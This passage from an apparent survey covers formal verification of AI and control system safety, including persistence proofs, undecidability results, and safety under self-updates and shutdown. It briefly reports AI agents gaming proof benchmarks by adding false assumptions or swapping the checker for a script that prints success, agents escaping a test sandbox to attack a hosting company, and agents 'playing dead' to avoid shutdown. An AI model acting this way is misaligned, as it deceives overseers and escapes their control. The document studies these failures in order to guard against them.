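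For realistic systems, a suitable β is hard to guess. Edwards and colleagues train a neural network to serve as β, then use an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula, to search for a state that breaks one of the three properties. They add any such state to the training data and repeat the cycle until the solver proves that none exists. The training needs no guarantee, because the solver checks the result. However, the solver limits how large the network can be. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods that learn a barrier and a controller together still rely heavily on such solvers, whose computation grows exponentially for deep networks.

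Another approach is to compute *reachable sets*. Starting from the set of all possible initial states, a tool computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then does the same for two steps, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no run is unsafe up to the last step computed. As in bound propagation, the sets usually include states the system cannot reach, and this excess tends to grow with each step. If a set contains an unsafe state, the system may not actually be able to reach it, so the tool has to report an inconclusive result.

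*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces the excess by analysing the neural controller and the equations of motion as one graph, so that the bounds reflect how later states depend on earlier ones. If the bounds are too loose, the paper's tool, CLIPPER, splits the states at an intermediate step as well as at the start. The paper tests CLIPPER on twelve problems from a 2025 competition, including adaptive cruise control and aircraft control. Eight of the claims hold, of which CLIPPER proved six and the best competing tool proved five. CLIPPER needed half a second for the cruise control problem and more than 14 minutes for one navigation problem. Every tool failed on a quadrotor with twelve state variables and on a spacecraft docking problem with only four.

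The results cover between 10 and 50 time steps and apply to versions of the problems in which time advances in discrete steps. The limited number of steps is a serious restriction, because a car's safety shouldn't depend on how long the trip lasts.

### From a proof about physics to a condition on a network

*Differential dynamic logic* can prove claims for unlimited time. Its formulas contain programs that mix computation with differential equations, and [α]φ means that φ is true in every state that the program α can reach. A typical claim is

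init → [(ctrl; plant)\*] safe.

Here "ctrl" is one decision by the controller, "plant" is the physical motion until the next decision, and the star repeats the pair any number of times. If the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", it is always safe.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, give the example of a car that must stop before an obstacle. Let *p* be the car's position, *o* the obstacle's, *v* the speed, *b* the braking power and *d* the largest disturbance, such as a slope, that can work against the brakes. The natural invariant is that the car still has room to stop:

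o − p > v² / (2(b − d)).

In an invented example, a car travelling at 20 m/s with 8 m/s² of braking and a 3 m/s² disturbance must be more than 40 metres from the obstacle. The controller may always brake, and it may accelerate only if the inequality will still be true at its next decision. Both choices preserve the invariant, and the invariant implies p < o, so the car never reaches the obstacle. No algorithm can prove every true formula of this kind, so people guide the proof in a tool called KeYmaera X.

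The controller in this proof is an *envelope*, a rule that permits several actions and leaves the choice open. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed how to put a neural network in its place without repeating the proof about the physics. One first proves the envelope safe, using an invariant Inv. From that proof, a program derives a formula Allowed(x, a), which says whether the envelope permits action *a* in state *x*. For a network *g*, it remains to prove

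∀x: Inv(x) → Allowed(x, g(x)).

This is a static condition on the network alone. If it holds, the network only takes actions that the envelope permits, so the original proof covers every run with the network, and the system is safe for unlimited time. This is another refinement argument. Unlike the early ACAS Xu properties, the condition is enough to prevent a collision, because it comes from a proof about the physics.

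The derived conditions contain squares and products, but ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace these terms with linear bounds, run an ordinary verifier, and check any apparent counterexample against the exact formula. They applied the method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, considering only intruders in level flight. For two of the eight possible previous advisories, they proved that the network's advice never leads to a collision from any state in the invariant. For the other six, they found thousands of regions of unsafe inputs. In one case, the system told the pilot to climb, then reversed the advice, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

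The proofs exclude cases in which the network advises that there is no conflict, and even the two good cases had counterexamples when intruders could climb or descend. The largest network was small, with 270 ReLU units, but the proof covers every input in a broad range, not just a small neighbourhood around one image. The method also showed that an airship controller that performed very well on average was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely gusts of wind could make it fail. Ordinary testing could easily miss this weakness.

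Later work has moved closer to real vehicles. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a highway car in a single lane never collides, however long the trip, even if reaction time and braking force vary. When they used the result to check a neural controller, they found many counterexamples, as well as inconsistencies between the written specification and the simulator. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) gives the same kind of invariant proof for a model of a controller from Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. The researchers had to redo an earlier proof in full because it relied on commands that newer versions of KeYmaera X no longer offer.

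These methods need equations of motion, which a customer service agent doesn't have. The nearest equivalent for such an agent is Moon and Varshney's approach, in which the framework restricts the agent to permitted actions and nobody has to prove anything about the language model.

### Proofs written by AI

Finding invariants used to take experts weeks or longer, and AI systems now do some of this work. In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested how well AI systems do it. Their benchmark contains 265 claims about 95 specifications written in TLA+, a language widely used to describe distributed systems. Given a specification and a claim, the AI must produce either a counterexample or a complete proof that an independent checker accepts.

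One claim about etcd, a data store whose servers elect a leader for each numbered term, is that no two servers lead in the same term. The claim is not inductive because it leaves out how a server becomes leader. The AI's invariant added two facts: every leader has votes from a quorum, such as a majority of the servers, and no server votes for two candidates in one term. Any two quorums share at least one server, so two leaders in the same term would need a server that voted for both, which the second fact rules out.

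The test used 70 claims about twelve specifications, with three attempts at each:

| Model, at its highest effort setting | Claims proved | Cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 of 70 (44.3%) | $329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 of 70 (42.9%) | $1,086 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 of 70 (21.4%) | $5,602 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 of 70 (10.0%) | $31 |

Sol and Astra proved all 15 claims about a protocol that keeps processor caches consistent, including liveness claims. No model proved that another cache protocol, Wildfire, refines the memory model it is supposed to implement. Most failed attempts ended with an incomplete proof, typically because the model had not found a strong enough invariant. In another 537, the model gave the whole claim to an automatic solver without breaking it into manageable parts.

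The choice of invariant mattered more than effort. For ZooKeeper, a coordination service, Terra wrote about 13,000 lines on message queues and synchronisation but proved neither of two claims about leadership. Astra proved both by treating recorded votes and acknowledgements still in transit as support for a leader, which allowed one argument to cover most steps.

Some agents cheated. One added a false assumption, from which it could prove anything. Another relied on a lemma it had not proved, and a third replaced the proof checker with a script that printed a success message. The researchers prevented this by making the specification read-only, tracking which lemmas each proof depends on, and rechecking the final file on a clean machine.

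*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, reported much higher success rates. It translated TLA+ specifications into the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and tested eleven models on 40 claims. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro proved all of them, while the open-weight gpt-oss-120b proved none. Liveness claims were the hardest. The eleven models together succeeded in 58 of 110 attempts at them with one of the two translation methods, compared with 73 to 76 in each of the other three categories.

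The two benchmarks differ largely because of how the researchers chose the claims. Strelbytska and colleagues kept only claims that an Opus model had already proved, which favours Opus. Cheng and colleagues remove claims that have become too easy, and they tested only GPT models. On a broader set of 5,160 automatically translated claims, the Opus pipeline proved 3,094, and some of the rest may be false.

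A 44% success rate is less worrying for proofs than it would be for translating English rules into logic, because a checker rejects an AI's failed proofs, whereas a wrong translation can pass unnoticed.

### A limit on every method

No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe. Kang and Kim derive this limit directly from Turing's result that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. The best-known result of this kind is *Rice's theorem*, which rules out a procedure for deciding any non-trivial property of the function a program computes. Kang and Kim don't use it because whether a program escapes from its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs, depends on what the program does during the run and not only on its output.

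Suppose some program Q breaks the safety rule, but simulating another program does not. For any program M, we can build a new program that simulates M and then, if M halts, runs Q. This new program is unsafe exactly when M halts. A procedure that could always tell whether a program is unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

More capable AI does not remove the limit. Suppose an AI proposes attacks on a program, a checker tests each one, and the search stops after some fixed budget. Kang and Kim prove that any such search misses every violation in infinitely many unsafe programs. If it failed on only finitely many, adding a list of those programs would turn it into a perfect procedure, which cannot exist.

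The theorem concerns a single procedure for all programs, so a particular program can still have a proof, as the repaired deploying agent does. But some safe programs have no proof in a given mathematical theory, and a search cannot always show whether no proof exists or one is just hard to find. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design a system together with its proof, instead of building it first and hoping that a proof exists.

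### Four conditions for relying on a proof

Even a completed proof protects a deployed system only under four conditions, which Kang and Kim set out.

**The proof checker must accept only valid proofs.** In 2026, AI systems helped find several flaws in Lean, a widely used proof checker. An OpenAI agent used one of them to prove a contradiction in two ways, and any claim can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed the flaws. Checking the proof with a second, independent checker reduces the risk of accepting an invalid proof, as does keeping the checker's core small enough for people to inspect.

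**The mathematical theory is consistent.** An inconsistent theory proves everything, including false safety claims. If a consistent theory proves that no run contains a violation, the claim is true. Otherwise some finite run would contain a violation, and the theory could prove that by calculating the run step by step, which would contradict its proof of the claim. A consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, but this is the least worrying of the four assumptions because mathematicians have studied the standard theories for about a century without finding a contradiction.

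The formal claim must match what people mean by "safe", because a proof can be valid even if it proves the wrong formula. Vacuous or badly bracketed temporal logic formulas fail this condition, and so does a definition of "breach" that omits some kinds of harm.

**A safety proof assumes that the deployed system can do nothing that the model leaves out.** In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on hacking exercises in an isolated environment. The agents escaped through the package registry, a component for downloading software, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment, but it treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, and the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a safety proof based on the same assumption would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

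The first two conditions are much the same for every proof, so work on them helps everyone who writes one. The fourth has to be checked again for each deployed system. It requires that the real software give the repaired deploying agent no way to make an irreversible change while the check is off, even through a general-purpose command line or a tool that another team adds later.

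## Specifying and proving persistence

People call a safety claim "persistent" in three senses. Let *p* be the condition that the approval check is on. The claim □p means that the check is on at every moment. The claim ◇□p means that the check stays on from some point onward. It may be off before then, and nobody has to know in advance when that point comes. The third sense is that *p*, or a formula about *p*, stays true after somebody changes the system, for example by retraining the language model or letting the agent rewrite its own code.

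A proof of □p also proves ◇□p. Neither settles whether the claim survives a change.

### Normal again and again, but never for good

The repaired deploying agent opens an exception from N with probability 0.02, returns from E to N with probability 0.51, and never reaches B.

This agent satisfies recurrence, □◇N, with probability 1. To violate it, the agent would have to enter E and never leave. The chance of staying in E for *k* more tasks is 0.49ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as *k* grows, so any given exception has probability zero of lasting forever. An endless exception could begin at only countably many positions in a run, and a countable union of probability-zero events also has probability zero.

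By the same argument, persistence, ◇□N, has probability 0. The chance of completing *k* further tasks without a new exception is 0.98ᵏ, which is about two in a billion for 1,000 tasks. This tends to 0 as *k* grows, so a normal stretch has probability 0 of lasting forever, wherever it begins. The agent therefore violates ◇□N almost surely, even though it spends about 96% of its tasks in N. The result would be the same if the probability of an exception were one in a million instead of 0.02, and would change only if that probability were exactly zero.

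*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves a related result for systems with continuous states and random disturbances. Under certain assumptions, such a system can stay within its permitted states forever with positive probability only if those states contain a *robustly invariant set*, a non-empty set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. The deploying agent has no such set inside N, because a new exception can always begin. A designer who wants persistence has to build such a set into the system and then show that every run eventually enters it.

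### Fairness

Without probabilities, even □◇N fails, because N, E, E, E, … is a possible run. The usual remedy is a *fairness assumption*, which excludes runs that postpone an available step for ever.

Schewe, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2025), in *TREBL*, state fairness for Event-B, a method that describes a system as a set of events. Each event has a guard, which determines when it may occur, and an action, which changes the state. An event is "enabled" when its guard is true, and fairness requires, for each event,

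□(enabled → ◇fired).

The step "open" takes the agent from N to E, and the step "close" takes it from E to N. Whenever the agent is in E, "close" is enabled, so by fairness it eventually fires and returns the agent to N. This proves □◇N.

Fairness for "close" is not enough to prove ◇□N, because it still allows the run that alternates between N and E. Requiring fairness for "open" as well would make every fair run violate ◇□N, because "open" is enabled whenever the agent is in N and every fair run would therefore contain infinitely many exceptions.

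In this example, the fairness assumption is that whenever the check is off, staff will eventually switch it back on. The assumption sets no deadline, so nobody can refute it from a log, and anyone who relies on the proof needs some other reason to believe the assumption.

### A budget of three exceptions

To make ◇□N true, the designers have to limit the exceptions. Suppose the software allows three over the agent's lifetime. The designers add a counter *c* to the state, starting at 3. The event "open" now requires c > 0 and lowers *c* by 1, and no event raises *c*.

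The counter can fall at most three times. After its last fall, the agent opens no more exceptions, so once the agent is in N, it stays there. If it is still in E, fairness for "close" eventually takes it to N. Every run that is fair to "close" therefore satisfies ◇□N.

The drawback of the budget is that the fourth urgent task must wait for approval like any other. Resetting the counter every January would solve that problem but invalidate the proof, because *c* could then rise.

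The argument generalises to a rule by Hoang and Abrial, which Schewe and colleagues build into their logic. It uses a *variant*, a quantity *t* computed from the state whose values cannot fall for ever. Natural numbers are the simplest choice. To prove ◇□p, one shows two things about every step from a state *s* to a state *s′*:

- If *p* is false in *s*, then t(s) > 0 and t(s′) < t(s).
- If *p* is true in *s*, then t(s′) ≤ t(s).

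If *p* were false infinitely often in a run, *t* would fall infinitely often without ever rising, which is impossible. The proof must also show that no run gets stuck in a state where *p* is false. These conditions all concern single states and steps, so ordinary logic is enough to prove them.

The counter *c* does not fall while the agent stays in E, so it is not yet a variant. Suppose the software also forces every exception to end within five tasks. Let *d* be the number of tasks left in the current exception, with *d* = 5 on entry and *d* = 0 in N. Then *t* = 5*c* + *d* is a variant that starts at 15. Opening an exception lowers 5*c* by 5 and raises *d* by 5, so *t* stays the same. Every task that begins in E either lowers *d* by 1 or ends the exception and sets *d* to 0, so *t* falls. The agent therefore spends at most 15 tasks in E in total on every run, and the proof no longer relies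 on fairness.

The rule for recurrence drops the second condition. The quantity must fall while *p* is false, but it may rise while *p* is true. The countdown *d* can therefore restart with each new exception and still prove □◇N on its own. A proof of persistence needs a quantity that never rises.

The two conditions must hold in every state the model allows, including states that no run can reach. A state in E with d = 0 and c = 0 would break the rule, so the modeller has to exclude it, much as one strengthens a claim until it becomes an inductive invariant.

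Schewe and colleagues also prove that a suitable variant exists for every true persistence claim about infinite runs, if the modeller may add fields to the state. One added field collects values from the steps the system takes outside *p*. A second holds, from the start, the most that the first will ever collect. The variant is the difference in size between the two. The method therefore covers every such claim, but the construction gives little help in finding a proof, because filling in the second field requires knowing how the run will turn out.

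### Persistence in physical systems

Sogokon and colleagues give an example from oil drilling. A drill bit can repeatedly stick and break free, and these oscillations damage the pipes. The requirement that they die out is

◇[0,T] □[0,∞) Steady,

where "Steady" keeps the speed of rotation between two bounds, the lower of which is above zero. The formula □Steady would be too strong for a drill that starts from rest.

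The deadline T makes this claim much easier to prove. The drill becomes permanently steady no later than T if and only if it is steady at all times from T onwards. The formula is therefore equivalent to □[T,∞) Steady, which is a safety property. One unsteady moment at or after T violates it, and a barrier certificate that includes a clock could prove it. Without a known T, the claim becomes ◇□Steady, which no single unsteady moment can violate.

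Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Closure Certificates*, give a method for proving such claims without a deadline. It covers systems that move in discrete steps but may have continuous states. Let V be the region that the system must visit only finitely often, such as the unsteady speeds. A *closure certificate* is a bounded function T(x, y) on pairs of states, together with a fixed number ξ > 0, that meets three conditions:

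1. For every step from *x* to *x′*, T(x, x′) ≥ 0.
2. For every such step and every state *y*, if T(x′, y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0.
3. For every starting state *x₀* and all *y* and *z* in V, if T(x₀, y) ≥ 0 and T(y, z) ≥ 0, then T(x₀, z) ≤ T(x₀, y) − ξ.

The first two conditions ensure that T(x, y) is at least zero whenever the system can get from *x* to *y*. Suppose a run from *x₀* visited V infinitely often, at *y₀*, *y₁*, *y₂* and so on. Each T(x₀, yᵢ) would be at least zero, because the run reaches *yᵢ*. But the third condition makes this value drop by at least ξ from each visit to the next. Since T is bounded, the value would become negative after finitely many visits, which is a contradiction.

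As an invented example, suppose the strength of a vibration lies between 0 and 1 and halves at every step, and *V* is the set of strengths of at least 0.1. Let *T*(*x*, *y*) = *y* if *y* ≤ *x*/2, and −1 otherwise. A step leads from *x* to *x*/2, so the first condition holds. If *y* is at most half of *x*/2, it is also at most half of *x*, so the second condition holds. For the third condition, *z* is at most *y*/2 and *y* is at least 0.1, so the value falls from *y* to *z* by at least 0.05.

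A variant must never rise at any step, whereas a closure certificate only has to fall from one visit to V to the next and may rise in between. But a closure certificate depends on two states instead of one, so it takes more computation to find. One search method looks for a polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares, and the amount of computation depends on the size of a matrix. By Murali and colleagues' formula, a system with six state variables and polynomials of degree 4 needs a 28 × 28 matrix for a barrier certificate and a 91 × 91 matrix for a closure certificate. The method can also miss valid certificates, since some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares.

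Closure certificates can prove any formula of linear temporal logic, not only persistence. As in model checking, one combines the system with an automaton for the negated formula. It is then enough to prove the persistence claim that the combined system visits the automaton's accepting states only finitely often.

Sometimes no single function of the chosen form works. In *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates*, Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026) instead use a series of simpler functions. The first covers pairs of states one step apart, the next covers pairs two steps apart, and the last covers all pairs further apart. They prove persistence this way for a system with three state variables.

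For continuous-time models, Edwards and colleagues use a certificate in which one part shows that every trajectory reaches a goal set and another shows that it then remains in a larger final set. Sogokon and colleagues describe the same division for a vehicle that must reach the neighbourhood of its station and wait there.

### Why watching a run cannot settle the question

No finite record of the repaired agent, however long, can confirm or refute ◇□N, because the transition system allows two continuations. The agent may stay in N from the next task onwards, in which case the whole run satisfies ◇□N, or it may alternate between N and E forever, in which case the run violates it.

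A finite run can sometimes settle simpler claims. One visit to B refutes □¬B, and one visit to N confirms ◇N. But a monitor for ◇□N whose only information about the system is the run so far must output "undecided" forever.

A monitor that also has a model of the agent can sometimes reach a verdict on ◇□N. With the budget of three exceptions, the model allows no further exception once the agent has returned to N with c = 0, so the monitor can report that ◇□N is satisfied. But that verdict depends on the counter working as modelled, which the monitor's record of past exceptions cannot guarantee.

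### Learning to satisfy a persistence claim

The same difficulty limits *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from trial and error. A common standard, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, requires the learner to find, with high probability, a strategy whose chance of satisfying the formula is close to the best possible. The number of trials needed may depend on the number of states and actions, the formula, and the required accuracy, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

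Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that a PAC learner exists for a formula exactly when the formula is *finitary*. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a formula as finitary if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "The agent does not reach B in its first 1,000 tasks" is finitary. The formulas ◇□N and □◇N are not finitary, and neither is the plain safety property □¬B. The theorem also applies to learners that can restart a simulator in any state.

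To see why, suppose an agent can deploy code with tool X or tool Y. In one world, X opens a brief exception with probability δ at each task and Y never does. In the other, the tools are swapped. The safe tool satisfies ◇□N with probability 1, and the other with probability 0. If the learner has a million trials and δ is one in ten million, it has about a 90% chance of seeing no exception, which leaves it no basis for choosing. For any larger number of trials, δ can be small enough to cause the same problem. The 2021 framework paper uses a pair of nearly identical environments in the same way to rule out PAC learners for safety properties.

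Extra assumptions can restore guarantees, such as a known lower limit *p* on the probability of every step that can happen. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses the fact that such a step stays unseen in *y* attempts with probability at most (1 − p)ʸ. If *p* is one in a thousand, about 4,600 attempts reduce that chance to 1%. But the limit is hard to justify. For the original deploying agent, we cannot establish from the logs that a breach during an exception is either impossible or not very rare.

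Another assumption is that the players can ensure that they eventually reach a target. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) uses this assumption to replace the infinite future with an effective horizon of at most |S|/p_T steps, where |S| is the number of states and p_T is the smallest chance, from any state, of reaching the target within |S| steps. For the repaired agent's two states with N as the target, p_T is about 0.76, so the horizon is at most about 2.6 tasks. This helps with goals that are complete once the agent reaches the target, but not with ◇□N, which is never complete.

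Persistence becomes easier if the agent can get from any state to any other, because it can then recover from any mistake. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) shows that, under this assumption, the highest achievable probability of meeting a goal is either 0 or 1 for any goal that a bad start cannot spoil, such as ◇□N. But the assumption excludes the systems that worry people most, those with a state like B that the agent can never leave.

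### Whether safety survives an update

So far the system's rules have stayed fixed. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether an algorithm can tell in advance if a safety property of a self-rewriting program will still hold after the next rewrite.

Each program *g* computes a function, which may have no value for some inputs because the program runs for ever on them. A property P is a set of such functions, the ones that count as safe. An *update operator* Φ is a computable procedure that takes any program and always returns a next version, Φ(g). Gumbau Mezquita makes three assumptions:

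- If two programs compute the same function, so do their updates.
- The program that never halts on any input is unsafe, and so is its update.
- At least one safe program *q* has an unsafe update.

The set of programs whose safety status the update preserves is

PRESERVE = {g : g ∈ P if and only if Φ(g) ∈ P}.

The set contains safe programs that stay safe and unsafe programs that stay unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide membership. The first assumption implies that whether *g* belongs to the set depends only on the function *g* computes. The second implies that the program that never halts belongs to the set, and the third implies that *q* does not. Membership is therefore a non-trivial property of the computed function, so it is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

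According to a corollary, under the same assumptions no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe. This does not follow, because an algorithm for known-safe programs has to be correct only about those programs and need not decide membership in PRESERVE for all programs.

The paper's own example refutes the corollary. In it, P is "the program halts on every input", and the update keeps the program's answer for input 0 but makes it run forever on every other input. The update therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "not preserved" is correct for every program known to be safe. In this example, no algorithm can decide whether the current program is safe.

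A weaker claim is still true. For *some* properties and updates, it is undecidable whether the updated program is safe, even when the original program is known to be safe. Let P be "g(0) = 0", and let the update produce a program that, on any input, first runs *g* on input 1 and returns 0 if that run halts. If g(1) halts, the updated program returns 0 on every input and is safe. Otherwise, it never halts and is unsafe. This property and update meet all three assumptions.

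Given any program M, we can build a program *g* that returns 0 on input 0 and, on input 1, runs M and then returns 0. We know *g* is safe, because g(0) = 0 whatever M does. Its update is safe exactly when M halts. An algorithm that could predict whether the next version is safe would therefore solve the halting problem.

The corollary is also too strong in stating that one can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. A counterexample keeps P as "g(0) = 0" and uses a different update. If g(1) halts, the update adds 1 to g(1) and leaves everything else alone. If g(1) does not halt, the update makes g run forever on input 0. This operator also meets the three assumptions. If the first program returns 0 on every input, each version computes a different function from the last, since g(1) keeps growing, yet every version is safe. The inductive invariant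 "g(0) = 0 and g(1) halts" proves this, because it is true of the first version and every update preserves it.

### Updates that come with a proof

A developer can hold back any update whose safety is unclear, and so does not need a procedure that gives the right answer for every program.

One option is to let the system change itself only in a few fixed ways, each of which provably preserves P. Gumbau Mezquita's third assumption then fails, so the theorem does not apply. However, the system cannot improve itself in any other way.

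*Proof-carrying code* allows any update that comes with a formal proof that the new version is safe. A checker installs the new version if the proof is valid and otherwise keeps the old one. If the first version is safe, so is every later one, by induction. The checker never has to decide whether an update without a valid proof is safe, but it will reject some safe updates as a result.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that re-checking after each update carries no general guarantee of correctness, which is true of testing but not of valid proofs. One of Gumbau Mezquita's constructions is a series of programs in which version *t* is correct on inputs 0 to *t* and wrong on all larger ones. If the tests of version *t* cover exactly the inputs up to *t*, every version passes despite being unsafe. A valid proof about a program's code covers all inputs, though proof-carrying code may still reject a safe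 update.

In practice, the old version must keep running, or the system must pause, until the checker finishes. Otherwise the new version acts for a time without a certificate. Updates must also be unable to alter the checker or the specification. A self-modifying system with access to its own checker could replace it, as one agent did in the tests by Cheng and colleagues.

Some proofs remain valid after an update. The proof that the repaired deploying agent never reaches B relies on the software that withholds irreversible tools, not on the language model, so retraining the model cannot invalidate it as long as that software stays the same. But the 0.51 probability of ending an exception may need to be measured again after each update.

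### Small changes of setting

Even an unchanged agent may behave differently in new surroundings. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study this problem for shutdown behavior in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. They model the setting as a Markov decision process with a set of "safe states", such as being switched off, that the agent cannot leave. Reaching a safe state then means staying in one for good, which makes "the agent eventually shuts down" a persistence claim.

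The first theorem concerns agents that choose nearly the best strategy for a known reward. Suppose every strategy within some margin of the best reaches a safe state within *k* steps on average. Then in a similar enough setting, every strategy within half that margin of the best does so within *k* + 1 steps on average. Two settings are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other with similar rewards and similar chances of moving to similar states.

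The theorem also requires that no unsafe state in the new setting closely resemble a safe one, and it is false without that condition. Gunter and colleagues construct a "playing dead" state that differs from shutdown only in that the agent can choose an action with a tiny chance of waking it up. Every action that used to lead to shutdown now leads to this state. The change can be arbitrarily small, yet the agent never shuts down. The deploying agent has the same weakness, since raising its chance of a new exception from zero to any positive number lowers the probability of ◇□N from 1 to 0.

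Eventual shutdown is also a weak form of safety, because the agent may resist for a while and do harm first. Gunter and colleagues point out that adding a small chance of shutdown to every step would make any agent meet this requirement, though nobody would consider that fix adequate.

Their second theorem concerns a fixed strategy, such as a language model with unchanging weights, and allows the agent to fail to shut down with some small probability. A state includes the *embedding* of the model's input, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. If embeddings and transition probabilities shift slightly, the probability of shutdown falls by at most the size of the change times

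(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × |S_safe|,

where |S_safe| is the number of safe states. The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 if the agent tends to run for a long time before it shuts down.

With one safe state and λ = 0.9, the factor is 110, so a change of size 0.001 lowers the probability of shutdown by at most 0.11. With λ = 0.99, the factor is 10,100, and the bound for the same change exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The size of a change also grows with the number of states, because it includes the number of states times the total shift in the embeddings. The bound is therefore more informative for short tasks with few possible states than for agents that run unattended for days.

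## Specifying return to normal and detecting norm drift

Even the repaired deploying agent keeps opening exceptions, and in many systems nobody can prevent departures from normal altogether. A designer can still require the system to return to normal. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, stated such a requirement for networks in which each computer sees only its own state and its neighbours' states. He divided the states of the whole network into legitimate and illegitimate ones. In the designs he knew of, a network in an illegitimate state could remain in one for ever.

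A *self-stabilising* system reaches a legitimate state after finitely many steps from any starting state, and every step from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state. Every run therefore satisfies the persistence formula ◇□legitimate, including runs that begin in states the system would never reach by itself.

Those extra runs make the requirement harder to prove. For the agent with a budget of three exceptions, the modeller could exclude the state in which an exception is open but its countdown has no tasks left, because the agent never reaches it in normal operation. A proof of self-stabilisation has to include that state, since a memory fault or an intruder could put the agent there. The software therefore needs a step that leads out of it. "Finitely many" can also mean a very large number. If a fault raises the budget from three exceptions to a million, the agent still stabilises,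 but perhaps only after a million exceptions.

Without a budget, the repaired agent is not self-stabilising. If N is the only legitimate state, a new exception can always take the agent out of it. Counting E as legitimate too solves that problem, but then nothing requires exceptions to end. In either case the agent cannot recover from B, whereas self-stabilisation suits damage that a system can undo.

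### Recover, then hold

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, drop the demand that the system stay normal for ever. They study systems in which software controls physical equipment, such as a car that must keep to its lane. Another vehicle may crowd the car out of its lane now and then, so they require it to get back quickly and then stay there for a good while. In signal temporal logic, with G as another way of writing □, the requirement is

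R_{α,β}(φ) = ¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ.

Here φ is the normal condition. It must become true within time α (*recoverability*) and then stay true for a duration β (*durability*). The round bracket means that φ may fail again as soon as β is over.

For the deploying agent, let φ be N, α be five tasks and β be 30 tasks, with the formula evaluated when the agent enters E. With the original transition table, the chance that the agent is back in N within five tasks is about 0.953. To stay there for 30 tasks, it must then go 29 more steps without a new exception, which has a chance of 0.98²⁹, or about 0.557. The agent therefore satisfies the formula only about 53% of the time. Faster recovery would barely help, but cutting the chance of a new exception from 2% to 0.2% per step would raise the figure to about 90%.

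Because the formula uses "until", only the first return to normal counts. A similar formula, ◇[0,α]□[0,β)φ, accepts any run with a long normal stretch that begins before the deadline. If no more exceptions follow, the run E, N, E, N, N, N, … satisfies this second formula because a long stretch begins at position 3, but it violates R because the first return lasted only one task. Chen and colleagues chose the first return so that each departure has a single recovery time and a single duration.

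From these two measurements they compute a paired score,

(α − recovery time, duration − β).

If the agent recovers in 2 tasks when the limit is 5, and then completes 40 normal tasks when 30 are required, it scores (3, 10). A negative number is the amount by which the run missed a limit.

Some pairs have no natural order. A run that scores (2, 5) holds for longer than one that scores (3, 3) but recovers more slowly, so Chen and colleagues leave the two unranked. They do rank (1, 1) above (−2, 3), because only the first meets both limits. Their rule compares the sums of the signs before it compares the numbers. As a result, a run that meets both limits exactly and scores (0, 0) ties with a run that recovers too late and scores (−1, 5).

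To cover every departure during an interval I, Chen and colleagues write G_I R(φ) and read it as applying the requirement to each recovery. Taken literally, the formula is much stricter. It also applies R at the last normal moment before a new departure. Since φ is true at that moment, the "until" leaves no time for recovery, and φ would have to hold for the full duration β, but it fails one step later. If β is at least two steps, the formula therefore forbids every new departure during I, even after a thousand normal tasks. Their own numerical example includes a failing score of (1, −1) from a moment when the signal was still normal. A formula that judges each of the deploying agent's exceptions once is

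□((N ∧ XE) → X R₅,₃₀(N)).

The position of "always" matters just as much. In a simulated delivery, a drone's load made it spiral as it climbed beside a building, and it repeatedly came closer to the building than the permitted 1.5 metres. Each recovery had to happen within four seconds and last at least four seconds. For the condition "the distance is at least 1.5 metres", one of the two worst scores was (−0.25, 5.8), from a recovery that took 4.25 seconds and lasted 9.8. The other, (4, −4), arose only because the recording ended. For "the distance is at least 1.5 metres from now on", the same flight scored (−73.3, 48.7), because that condition became true only after the last violation.

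Recovering faster can make the recovery less durable. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that steers hard to get back into its lane, overshoots and leaves it again. A car that steers less sharply returns later but stays in the lane. The paper's controller, which works for linear equations of motion, computes all the best compromises between speed and durability, and a separate rule chooses among them. The deploying agent could have a similar problem if staff end an exception before the urgent work is finished and have to open another the next day.

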